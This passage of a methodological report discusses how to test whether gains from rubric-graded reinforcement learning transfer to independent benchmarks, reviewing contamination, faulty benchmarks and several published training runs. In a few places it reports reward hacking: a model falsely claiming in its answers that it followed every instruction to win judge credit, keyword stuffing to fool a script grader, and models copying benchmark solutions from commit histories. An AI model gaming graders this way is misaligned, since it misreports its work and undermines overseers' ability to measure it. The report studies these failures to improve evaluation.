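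A developer who watches the wrong signal may also stop training too early. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned household tasks in a text-based game from example runs. Its prediction error on held-out examples was lowest within the first few passes over the data, but its success rate could keep improving long afterwards, on both familiar and harder tasks. The developer should therefore train somewhat past an apparent peak, keep the earlier checkpoints, and go back to one only if several later scores are lower. The developer should not use the external benchmark to make this choice, so that its result remains an independent test.

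## What makes an external benchmark independent, and how is the test run?

An external benchmark is independent if it shares nothing with the training data that a model could have fitted, and if nobody has used its scores to make decisions about the model. The first condition depends on how the benchmark was built, and the second depends on how the developer runs the test. If the developer tunes the model against the benchmark, it is no longer independent, even if it meets the first condition.

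### What a benchmark can share with the training data

A test has disjoint construction if it shares no prompts, authors, templates, rubric conventions or judge with the training data. Few tests fully meet this standard, so it helps to check each possible link separately, as the table does for the nurses' dataset.

| Possible link | Error it would let through | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The model repeats an answer it learned for the same dog bite | Search the training data for the benchmark's prompts, including reworded copies |
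| Authors and data vendor | A habitual line about when to call back earns credit because people with the same guidelines wrote both sets of criteria | Find out who wrote each set and which company instructed them |
| Task templates | The model does well only when the user describes a single injury | Compare the structure of a sample of prompts from each |
| Tools and software environment | An agent has learned the quirks of one appointment-booking tool | Compare tool names, input formats and code |
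| Rubric conventions | Longer answers score higher because both sets of rubrics reward content and rarely penalise faults | Compare the kinds of criteria and their weights |
| Judge or grader | Any mention of tetanus earns credit | Regrade a sample with unrelated judges or human experts |
| Decisions informed by the benchmark's scores | The developer kept the version of the model that happened to suit the benchmark | Record who saw which scores, and when |

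Of the terms in the sum $S + A + T + J$, the external gain still includes part of $A$ if the benchmark shares a vendor or rubric conventions with the training data, part of $T$ if it shares templates or tools, and $J$ if it shares a judge. Shared prompts add further error through memorisation, and using the benchmark to make decisions adds error through selection.

A benchmark with different writers may still not be independent of the training data, because a company that sells training prompts might give both sets of writers the same guidelines and reviewers. A search for identical prompts can also miss reworded prompts that have the same answer. Even so, a simple search is worthwhile, since Yang and colleagues found nearly half of ResearchQA's validation prompts in their own training data.

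The table leaves out subject matter because a test of medical advice built by an unrelated team can still be fully independent of the nurses' dataset. A gain on that test would be real transfer, although only to a similar task.

### What changes when a program grades the test

Many external benchmarks use a program as the grader, such as one that runs a test suite on the code an agent wrote or compares a number in a spreadsheet with the correct one. A confident tone or a vague reference to the right topic doesn't affect the result. If a language model judge supplied the training reward, a gain on such a benchmark can't come from that judge's errors.

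A benchmark graded by a program can still be linked to the training data in other ways. People write the prompts, choose the templates and decide what the program checks, and if the same people made the training data, the model may have fitted their habits. An agent can also fit the way a grading program reads files, as Mehta and colleagues warned about their own holdout.

A program can also make errors that a model learns to exploit. Suppose the nurses replace their judge with a script that looks for the word "tetanus". A model would learn to include the word somewhere in its answer, and would pass any other team's test that searches for keywords in the same way. A program also measures only what it has checks for, so the models Yoon and colleagues trained could gain on IFBench while their answers got worse.

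Programs can check only some tasks, so choosing a benchmark with a programmatic grader also changes the kind of work being tested. If the nurses' model gains 15 points on its holdout and 2 on a set of coding problems, the difference may be due mostly to the change of task rather than to the judge.

### Running the test

The order of the steps matters, because a developer who has already seen the scores can't make the early choices again without knowing them.

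1. Before training, write down which benchmarks to use, in which versions and with which settings.
2. Keep their scores out of all decisions about the reward, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the choice of checkpoint and when to stop.
3. Run the starting model and the trained model with identical prompts, tools and sampling settings.
4. Score both with the benchmark's own method.
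5. Report every benchmark run, including those on which the score fell.

The first and last steps prevent a developer from picking favourable results. If training changed nothing, about six of twelve benchmarks would still show a small gain by chance, and reporting only those six would make the gains look like consistent transfer.

The second step covers the choice of starting model as well as later training decisions. Mehta and colleagues disclose that they considered scores on Toolathlon, one of their five benchmarks, when they chose their model family and the model that wrote their example runs. After that, they did not use external scores in the reward or to set hyperparameters, choose a checkpoint or decide when to stop training. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* similarly chose recipes and checkpoints using only scores on the benchmarks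 it counts as in-distribution.

The rule also applies across projects. Mehta and colleagues suggest a cycle in which developers train a model, test it on near and distant benchmarks, study its behaviour and use the results to plan the next round of data. This is a sensible way to improve a dataset, but after the first round those benchmarks have influenced the training data, so the developer needs new ones to show that the second round's gains transfer.

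For the third step, the developer should run the starting model again instead of copying its score from a leaderboard. Suppose the published score is 48%, but the starting model would score 52% with the developer's own software. If the trained model then scores 55%, the gain would appear to be 7 points when it is really 3. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), warns that infrastructure can affect coding results, so both models should also run on the same hardware. CAIS checked its own set-up by reproducing a published score, and it is useful to do the same before running either model.

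Testing agents requires particular care because developers often modify the software around the model during training. Mehta and colleagues, for example, moved very large tool outputs into files that the agent could search. If only the trained model had this feature in the test, the measured gain would include the effect of the software.

Their training reward also shows why the fourth step matters. An agent that met fewer than half of a task's criteria could still earn a minimum reward for effort: 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using several different tools. An agent that met none of the criteria could therefore earn 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40. The minimum reward helped training because the starting model rarely completed a task. For testing, Mehta and colleagues used each benchmark's own scoring, because under the training reward a model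 that had only learned to make more tool calls would have shown a gain.

It is a problem if a benchmark's official judge is also the training judge or a closely related model. The developer can then report the official score, for comparison with other people's results, and also score both models with an unrelated judge.

### Why tuning on an external test spoils it

Selecting a model by its external score tends to inflate that score through luck, as with a reused holdout. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Selection also favours whatever suits that particular test, even if it makes the model worse at other work.

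*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) reports the second effect in VQA-CP, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about pictures. Its makers wanted to catch models that guess from the question without looking at the picture. They took an existing dataset, grouped the questions by their opening words and correct answer, and assigned whole groups to either training or test. As a result, a kind of question usually answered "yes" in training was usually answered "no" in the test.

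The benchmark had no official validation set, so most researchers used the test set to tune their methods. Many of the methods also relied on knowing how the makers had split the data. To show how much these practices could inflate a score, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that uses only the first few words of the question, not the picture, and picks an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83.3% on yes-or-no questions and 49.3% on questions that ask for a number, while the best published scores they list were 72.8% and 31.1%. It scored only 55.4% on yes-or-no questions held out from the training data, and it was almost never right on test questions with other kinds of answer.

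They also trained a real model with an added penalty for answering correctly when shown the wrong picture. The table shows its accuracy without the penalty and at two penalty strengths.

| Strength of the penalty | Held out from training | VQA-CP test | VQA-CP test, without yes-or-no and number questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 38.8% | 44.0% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 46.0% |
| 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 44.2% |

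A researcher who tunes on the overall test score will choose a strength of 12. Compared with a strength of 5, this scores 4.2 points higher on the test overall, but 5.0 points lower on the held-out questions and 1.8 points lower on the test questions that are hardest to guess. Teney and colleagues chose both strengths by looking at test scores, so even the result for a strength of 5 is somewhat inflated.

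Tuning on an in-distribution test mostly selects settings that score well by chance, because settings that suit the training data tend to suit the test as well. Teney and colleagues argue that tuning on an out-of-distribution test is riskier, because the best settings for the test may be very different from the best settings for the training data. Their example is extreme, since VQA-CP's test answers were nearly a mirror image of its training answers. An ordinary external benchmark has no such simple relation to the training data, so tuning on it will probably do less harm, but the developer can't know how much less without another test that wasn't used for tuning.

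The developer still needs some data for choosing hyperparameters and deciding when to stop training. Teney and colleagues note that examples held out from training can't predict performance on a different distribution, although other researchers had found them adequate for these choices. In rubric-graded training, the developer can use a holdout graded by a strong reference judge. A developer with several external benchmarks could also use one for these choices and keep the rest for the final test.

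Researchers hid the damage on VQA-CP by training a second copy of each model on the original dataset and reporting that copy's in-distribution score. The original dataset had more balanced answers, so the same method behaved differently there. A developer should therefore take the holdout score and the external scores from the same checkpoint.

### When the model may have seen the benchmark

Public benchmarks often end up in pretraining data, and developers who start from someone else's model usually can't check whether this happened. Mehta and colleagues could not audit their starting model's pretraining data, so they claim only that the trained model scored differently from the starting model under the same conditions, after post-training that excluded the benchmarks' tasks and graders. They don't claim that the benchmarks were new to the starting model.

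This narrower claim is still useful because both models had the same pretraining, so any difference between them beyond random noise must come from post-training. The developer can search the post-training data, which is far smaller than the pretraining data, to check that it contains no benchmark tasks.

But knowledge from pretraining doesn't always cancel out. Suppose the pretraining data included 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, along with their solutions.

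| | Starting model passes | Trained model passes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks seen in pretraining | 15 (75%) | 19 (95%) | 20 points |
| 80 new tasks | 24 (30%) | 28 (35%) | 5 points |
| All 100 tasks | 39 (39%) | 47 (47%) | 8 points |

The trained model gained 8 points overall but only 5 on new tasks. This could happen if the starting model had memorised some solutions but stopped early or submitted them in the wrong format, and post-training corrected this. Contamination can also hide a gain. If the starting model had already passed all 20 familiar tasks, training could not have improved its score on them.

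The best protection against the model having already seen the test tasks is a benchmark with tasks written after the starting model's release, or one with prompts that have never been public. If only some tasks are recent enough, the developer can compare the gain on those with the gain on older ones.

### When the benchmark is faulty

An independent benchmark can still be a poor test. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It found that models were more likely to pass if they had seen the problems in training, because they had information missing from the task descriptions.

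In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, one of the five benchmarks Mehta and colleagues used. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks came from real software projects, and some were too strict, too vague or misleading. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmers had used, which an agent could only guess or remember.

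Faulty tasks can make a gain look either smaller or larger. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the measured gain is

$$G = 0.7\,G_{\text{sound}} + 0.3\,G_{\text{broken}}$$

If neither model can pass the broken tasks, $G_{\text{broken}}$ is zero, and a gain of 10 points on the sound tasks appears as 7. But models can pass some faulty tasks without solving the problem themselves. The Decoder also reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. If training taught an agent to look for solutions there, and it gained 20 points on the broken tasks and nothing on the sound ones, the benchmark would show a gain of 6 points with no improvement in programming. The grading program wouldn't detect this, since a copied solution passes the same tests as an original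 one.

Comparing results before and after training makes it practical to look for such problems, because only tasks whose results changed can contribute to the gain. Suppose that on 500 tasks, the trained model passes 60 that the starting model failed and fails 35 that the starting model passed. The gain is 5 points, and the developer has 95 pairs of attempts to read. If a published audit lists the faulty tasks, the developer can rescore both models without them and report the new gain alongside the original.

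### How far is a benchmark from the training data?

Developers often want to know how far a gain generalises, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a benchmark differs from a training dataset. Researchers have tried ordering benchmarks by judgement and labelling them by results.

In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) trained three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a program checking the final answers. They then tested the models on eight other maths benchmarks, ordered "roughly, by distance" from GSM8K. They used judgement to choose this order and give no formula for the distance. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, for runs with 16 sampled answers per training prompt.

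| Benchmark, nearest first | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat | Nemotron-Mini-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | +5.2 | +11.2 | +3.0 |
| MetaMathQA | +6.1 | +6.0 | +4.2 |
| OpenMath2 | +2.4 | +3.6 | +7.7 |
| NuminaMath | −1.0 | +2.8 | +3.5 |
| MATH-500 | +1.1 | +1.7 | +4.9 |
| IMO-Bench | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| AIME-2026 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| HMMT-2025 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

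Ghosh and colleagues conclude that transfer depends strongly on distance. The first two columns fit this, but the benchmarks also get harder down the list. Both of those models started at 0% on AIME-2026 and HMMT-2025, two sets of competition problems, so their lack of progress may have more to do with difficulty than with distance. The third model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning and could solve some competition problems before training. Its gains don't follow the order, with the largest on the third benchmark. (Its AIME gain is less impressive than it looks, because that set has only 30 problems.)

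*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* classifies benchmarks by how trained models score on them instead. It describes three specialist models, each trained by reinforcement learning on a different maths dataset from the same starting model. A benchmark counts as in-distribution if all three specialists score above 97% of the starting model's score on it, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. GSM8K and MATH500 are in-distribution, while AMC23 and two years of AIME are out-of-distribution. Thresholds of 95%, 96% and 98% give the same groups.

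This rule is circular as a way to test whether gains transfer. Suppose three versions of the nurses' model all improve on a test of legal letters that lawyers wrote and graded. That would be strong evidence of transfer, but the rule would label the legal test in-distribution, so the gains would not count as transfer. A benchmark can be out-of-distribution under this rule only if at least one specialist scored worse on it. The specialists' average loss of 11.4 points on the out-of-distribution group is therefore partly a consequence of the definition, and trying other thresholds doesn't remove the problem.

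The paper calls its labels a descriptive proxy, and it mainly studies how well a student model learns from the specialists. It also includes a small experiment that avoids the circularity by fixing the distance in advance. A model learned arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations in pretraining, and a copy of it, the teacher, then practised on problems with 11 to 14. A student trained to imitate the teacher acquired 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but only 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17. Distance here is measured in operations, so it doesn't depend on any model's score, although longer problems are also harder.

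Professional writing has no equivalent of counting operations, but a developer can still use the links in the checklist to describe each benchmark before training. A benchmark that shares only the judge with the training data is further away in that respect than one that shares both the judge and the templates. This gives only a partial order, since it can't rank a benchmark that shares only the judge against one that shares only the templates. It also doesn't measure distance in subject matter.

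Teney and colleagues recommend several tests that differ from the training data in degree and in kind, with a separate score for each. For the nurses' model, these might be injury questions from another team of clinicians, questions about medication, and letters about tax. If the model improves on the injury questions but not on the medication questions, the separate scores show where the gain stops, which a single average could not. This requires that the starting model had room to improve on all three tests.

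## What have training runs shown on external benchmarks?

Four training runs on data graded by criteria have results for both a holdout and external benchmarks. In each, scores rose on every external benchmark reported, but by fewer points than on the holdout. Three of the four runs come from Surge AI, which sells such data, and several of the benchmarks have some link to the training data.

### ComplexConstraints

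Surge AI's ComplexConstraints training set has 1,000 prompts, mostly for professional writing and planning. A typical rule is that no one with a religious dietary restriction may be assigned to prepare pork, so the model has to work out which employees that covers. Surge AI trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 900 of the prompts. A language-model judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the share of criteria met. On the 100 held-out prompts, this share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%.

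The trained model also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, two instruction-following benchmarks. Surge AI says it used no external benchmark to design the reward, tune the training or choose a checkpoint.

MultiChallenge has 273 multi-turn conversations with human-written rubrics. Surge AI trained only on single-turn prompts, yet the largest improvement on any part of the two benchmarks was 22.1 points, in following an instruction from earlier in a conversation. The model can't have learned this by fitting a multi-turn template, because the training data had none. Surge AI suggests that tracking about 19 criteria in one prompt takes the same skill as tracking a few over nine turns.

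AdvancedIF is less independent. Meta built it from 1,645 conversations in three groups: single prompts with six or more instructions, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and conversations governed by a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *AdvancedIF*). OpenAI's o3-mini judges the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion in its rubric. Human experts wrote all the prompts and rubrics. A footnote in the paper names Surge AI as the vendor, and Surge AI says it helped build the benchmark.

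Surge AI supplied both the training data and one of the two external tests, AdvancedIF. The prompts are different, but neither account says whether the two projects shared writers, guidelines or reviewers. A model that learned the habits of Surge AI's writers could therefore score higher on AdvancedIF without getting better at following other people's instructions.

The MultiChallenge result is some evidence against this explanation. A model that had mainly fitted the vendor's habits should have gained more on AdvancedIF, but the gain was larger on MultiChallenge, which comes from another group of researchers. The evidence is weak because the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and scoring.

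### Surge AI's comparison with Meta

Surge AI compares its 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF with the 6.7-point gain that Meta reported for its method, RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning). Surge describes its gain as out-of-distribution and says it came from 1,000 examples. It describes Meta's gain as in-distribution and says it came from a reward pipeline trained on about 5,000 and 14,000 prompts. Surge calls the comparison suggestive rather than controlled, because the models and methods differ.

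Meta's paper shows two further problems. RIFL trains three copies of the model Llama 4 Maverick, each for a different job:

1. The first copy learns to write rubrics from thousands of examples that experts wrote through Surge AI.
2. The second learns to judge answers from experts' verdicts. Its agreement with human verdicts rose from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.
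3. The third is the model that takes the tests. It trains on prompts written by Surge AI, with rubrics from the first copy and rewards from the second.

The 5,000 and 14,000 prompts trained the second copy, the judge. These figures exclude the prompts that trained the model under test, so they can't be compared with Surge AI's 1,000. The comparison also leaves out the data used to train Surge AI's own judge.

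The other problem is the label "in-distribution". He and colleagues say that their three benchmarks test both in-distribution and out-of-distribution generalisation. AdvancedIF is most likely the in-distribution one, since Surge AI's writers produced both its prompts and RIFL's training prompts. But AdvancedIF isn't a random sample of the training data. Experts wrote its rubrics, while a model wrote the training rubrics, and the test used a different judge. If a shared vendor is enough to make Meta's test in-distribution, then Surge AI's test is in-distribution too. Surge AI's test was probably further from its training data than Meta's was, because Surge AI's training prompts were all single-turn and about three-quarters of AdvancedIF is not, but that is only a difference of degree.

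MultiChallenge allows a fairer comparison because it doesn't come from Surge AI.

| Benchmark | Llama 4 Maverick | After RIFL | Gain from RIFL | Gain from ComplexConstraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 51.4% | 58.1% | +6.7 | +8.4 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4% | 40.3% | +2.9 | +10.1 |
| IFEval | 89.9% | 90.0% | +0.1 | not reported |

On MultiChallenge, Surge AI's run gained more than three times as much as Meta's. This suggests that Surge AI's data was better, but its 4-billion-parameter model may have had more to learn about long conversations than Meta's much larger one.

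He and colleagues also found that the form of the reward affects the result. RIFL normally gives a reward of 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, which is also how AdvancedIF scores answers. When they instead rewarded the share of criteria met, as Surge AI did, the AdvancedIF score rose only 2.2 points, to 53.6%. They suggest that the stricter reward pushes the model to satisfy whole rubrics and is less sensitive to the judge's errors on single criteria. Whatever the reason, about two-thirds of RIFL's 6.7-point gain depended on using the same scoring rule for the reward as for the benchmark.

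In early runs by He and colleagues, the model began claiming in its answers that it had followed all the instructions, and the judge gave it credit for these claims. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-assessment and one against answers that break off mid-sentence, and say this solved the problem.

### CoreCraft

The other two Surge AI runs trained agents, models that work through a task by calling software tools. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. The agent works on the shop's support desk and has 23 tools for searching and changing the records. One task is to check whether the parts in an order fit together, recommend a replacement for any that don't, and work out the new price.

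The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks and held out 150 at random. After each attempt, a language-model judge compared the agent's final response with a rubric written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria met. They used GRPO with 16 attempts per task and went through the training tasks once.

For the holdout, they used a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which the response met every criterion. That share rose 11.4 points, from 25.37% to 36.76%. They also ran four external tests.

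| Test | What the model does | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | calls one function correctly | 91.5% | 93.5% | +2.0 |
| BFCL Parallel | calls several functions in one turn | 91.0% | 95.5% | +4.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | handles a shop's customer-service conversations | 68.7% | 76.1% | +7.4 |
| Toolathlon | completes long tasks with many applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | +6.8 |

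These two parts of BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, test single steps of tool use. Toolathlon, short for Tool Decathlon, is much harder. Its 108 tasks, such as marking students' assignments or managing a cluster of servers, span 32 applications and are graded by the outcome of running them. Mehta and colleagues ran all 108 tasks three times with each model. The number of tasks completed on all three attempts rose from 10 to 19, so the improvement was not limited to occasional lucky attempts.

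The paper reports no shared writers, tasks or code between CoreCraft and these benchmarks. τ²-Bench Retail is very similar to CoreCraft in subject, since both involve looking up orders and applying a shop's policies. A gain there is still transfer, but only to similar tasks. Toolathlon is a better test of whether the agent learned anything useful outside retail.

The choice of tests is harder to assess. Mehta and colleagues report results for only the retail part of τ²-Bench, which is the closest to the training tasks, and leave out airlines, telecoms and banking. They also report only two categories of BFCL. They don't say when they chose these parts, or whether they looked at any external scores while developing the model.

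They believe the transfer came from the environment's realistic workflows, varied tasks and expert rubrics, but they had no comparison run to test this. A test would require training the same model on a version of the shop with synthetic tasks or simpler rubrics, which they list as future work.

### Long office tasks graded by programs

Overlaps are best documented for the run with 363 office tasks and 40 held-out ones, from the later paper on long-horizon agents. In that run, Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, and tested it before and after training.

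| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (all four domains) | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |

The model solved 11 of the 40 holdout tasks after training, up from 4. Its gains on external benchmarks were smaller, as in the other runs, even though this run had no judge to exploit.

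Toolathlon has the largest external gain and the most links to the training data. It inspired the training tasks, and Mehta and colleagues reused some of the code and input formats for its tools. An agent that had learned the input format for one of those tools would have an advantage on any Toolathlon task that uses it. They also chose their starting model and teacher (the model that wrote the example runs) partly based on Toolathlon scores.

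Because the starting model rarely completed a task, Mehta and colleagues first had the teacher, Kimi K2.6, attempt the 363 training tasks, and fine-tuned the model on 3,000 of its attempts that scored above 0.9. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Some of the transfer may therefore come from imitating a model that was already good at such work. The experiment wasn't designed to separate the effects of the two stages. The obvious next step would be to test the model after fine-tuning alone.

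CoreCraft's 6.8-point gain on Toolathlon makes it less likely that shared tool code is the whole explanation, since that paper reports no shared code. But the two runs used different models and training methods, so the 2.8-point difference isn't an estimate of what the shared code contributed.

SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2 are the furthest from the training tasks, which were office work and included no software engineering. The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore surprising, even allowing for the benchmark's many broken tasks. Terminal-Bench 2 tests command-line work, which the training tasks did include, yet its gain was the smallest of the five benchmarks.

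The model's BFCL-V4 average combines gains of about 5 points on multi-turn and agent tasks with slight losses in two categories, one of which tests for hallucinated calls. In an earlier evaluation on Toolathlon, its score on office tasks rose from 0% to 16.5%. Mehta and colleagues caution that a model starting from zero can gain a lot just by attempting and finishing tasks, which the minimum reward for effort directly encouraged.

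The reported model went through the tasks once during reinforcement learning. More passes didn't help, and performance was worse by the third. Mehta and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting and suggest that more varied tasks would be more useful than more passes.

### Scientific questions and tests that need no judge

The fourth run comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does not sell training data. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. The trained model saw only the question, while the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also saw the rubric and the question's source passage. The judge could give partial credit for a criterion.

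The study used 70% of the questions for training, 15% for choosing settings and checkpoints, and 15% for the final holdout. The same judge scored the holdout answers. The starting model earned 26.1% of the available weight, and a model fine-tuned on example answers from the same documents earned 41.8%. The model trained on rubric rewards earned 71.7%, a gain of 45.6 percentage points over the starting model.

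Bhattarai and colleagues then used four external tests with fixed answers, so a script could grade them.

| Test | What it asks | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school maths | 84.5% | 85.4% | +0.9 |
| MATH | competition maths | 50.1% | 52.9% | +2.8 |
| GPQA Main | graduate-level science, multiple choice | 25.2% | 33.9% | +8.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | a harder selection of GPQA questions | 24.2% | 32.3% | +8.1 |

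This is the widest difference between holdout and external gains in the four runs. Fitting the judge may not explain most of the 45.6 points, because a model could get much better at writing full answers to technical questions without getting much better at picking one of four options. But the holdout can't rule out judge exploitation. The rubrics list expected keywords, for instance, so a model could learn to pack its answers with technical terms. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the judge against humans or other judges.

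Regrading the held-out answers with an unrelated judge would help more here than adding another external benchmark, because it keeps the task the same.

The two GPQA results are better evidence of transfer than the maths results, but the reason for the gain is unclear. GPQA questions have four options, and the starting model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. It may have known too little science to do better, in which case the training improved its scientific reasoning, or it may often have failed to state its choice in a form the scoring script could read, in which case the training may have fixed the format. Bhattarai and colleagues used the same prompts and script for both models, which makes the comparison fair. That doesn't distinguish the two explanations, but counting each model's unreadable answers would. The two results are also not independent, because the Diamond questions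 are a subset of the Main ones.

Bhattarai and colleagues think GPQA scores improved more than maths scores because GPQA resembles the training questions, which were about science and rarely asked for calculation. They left the model fine-tuned on example answers out of the external tests, so it isn't clear whether the rubric rewards were needed for the gains.

### Training on general prompts

Two further studies trained models on ordinary chat prompts. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, argue in *QUBRIC* that writing a good rubric requires a good prompt. For example, a vague question about safe testosterone levels allows so many answers that nobody can list what a good one must contain. Their method rewrites the question as a specific case, a sports doctor reviewing an athlete's unusually high result, and then generates criteria for that case.

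They trained a Qwen2.5-32B model on 8,000 rewritten prompts and, for comparison, trained another copy with rubrics for the original prompts.

| Test | Before | Rubrics for original prompts | QUBRIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLawBench (Chinese legal practice) | 54.0 | 56.4 | 62.8 |
| MoReBench (moral reasoning) | 50.7 | 53.1 | 56.6 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 64.5 | 64.7 | 68.8 |
| MultiChallenge | 40.2 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
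| AdvancedIF (share of criteria met) | 82.2 | 81.2 | 84.2 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 71.0 | 68.6 | 76.5 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 51.6 | 51.2 | 58.9 |
| IFEval | 84.0 | 80.4 | 82.3 |

QUBRIC gained an average of 6.3 points on the first three tests, which are in domains the training didn't target. It lost 1.7 points on IFEval.

The size of these gains depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the legal and moral tests. After Anthropic retired that model, Zhang and colleagues regraded some of the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the legal gain fell from 8.9 points to 4.2. Both judges are also from the same model family as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of four models whose answers they used to build the training material. QUBRIC gained 4.3 points on MuSR, which avoids both problems because it has fixed answers.

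*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of generating rubrics by training three small Qwen models with each. All 15 trained models beat their starting versions on every measure. The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the three benchmarks also test general chat, so the gains show transfer to prompts from other sources more than to other kinds of work.

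That consistency is impressive, but GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards and GPT-4.1 graded the tests, so the two judges may share some errors. Longer answers also explain part of the result. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the new method gained 19.3 points on the plain score but only 9.5 on the version that corrects for answer length.

### The four main runs side by side

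| Run | Model | Training data | Source of the reward | Holdout gain | External gains | Known links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints | Qwen3-4B | 900 writing and planning prompts | language-model judge | +15.5 | AdvancedIF +8.4, MultiChallenge +10.1 | Surge AI supplied AdvancedIF's prompts and rubrics |
| CoreCraft | GLM 4.6 | 1,000 support-desk tasks | language-model judge | +11.4 | BFCL Simple +2.0, BFCL Parallel +4.5, τ²-Bench Retail +7.4, Toolathlon +6.8 | τ²-Bench Retail has a similar subject |
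| Long office tasks | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 363 office tasks | programs, after imitation of a teacher | +17.5 | Toolathlon +9.6, SWE-Bench Pro +5.8, τ²-Bench +5.3, BFCL-V4 +3.5, Terminal-Bench 2 +2.8 | tool code from Toolathlon, whose scores also guided the choice of model and teacher |
| Scientific documents | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | about 70,000 generated questions | language-model judge | +45.6 | GSM8K +0.9, MATH +2.8, GPQA Main +8.7, GPQA Diamond +8.1 | GPQA has a similar subject |

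The gains within a row aren't all on the same scale. For example, the ComplexConstraints holdout score counts individual criteria met, while the official AdvancedIF score counts answers that meet every criterion.

In three of the four runs, the largest external gain was on the benchmark closest to the training data: τ²-Bench Retail for the support desk, Toolathlon for the office tasks and GPQA for the scientific questions. Gaining real skill would produce this pattern, since practice usually helps most with similar work, but so would fitting features the benchmark shares with the training data. The exception is ComplexConstraints, whose larger gain was on the benchmark that Surge AI didn't help build.

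Each of the four accounts describes one trained model per dataset, so none shows how much the gains would vary across random seeds. These models improved on outside tests, but the results don't establish that the quality of the rubrics was the reason, because none of the accounts includes a run on worse data of the same size.

### The runs that nobody publishes

Developers rarely publish training runs whose gains failed to transfer. A company that sells training data has a reason not to, and academic researchers may find it harder to publish a method that didn't work. The published runs therefore probably show better transfer than the average run.

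Selective publication can exaggerate gains even when they are real. Suppose many developers train on similar data, the average external gain is 4 points, and results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. If developers publish only gains above 5 points, they will publish about 37% of the runs, with an average gain of about 7 points. The average published gain would be almost twice the true average, even though every published number was correct.

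Mehta and colleagues say they ran one full experiment at that scale, and Bhattarai and colleagues describe a single run, so neither group seems to have picked the best of many attempts. But a company can still choose which projects to write about. In its post on ComplexConstraints, Surge AI compares the result with its other runs that "produced transferable gains", but doesn't say whether any runs failed to produce them.

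Researchers do publish weak results when they serve as a baseline for something else. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of their model with rubrics for the original prompts, and it scored lower than the starting model on four of the eight tests in the table. Its reward on held-out prompts also fell while its training reward rose, so in this case the held-out reward was a warning sign. Goldstein and colleagues also published LIFT's very small gains on external benchmarks.

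Baselines have the opposite bias, because researchers have less reason to tune a method they hope to beat. The average result of rubric-graded training probably lies between these baselines and the headline runs.

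## How should a held-out gain be compared with an external gain?

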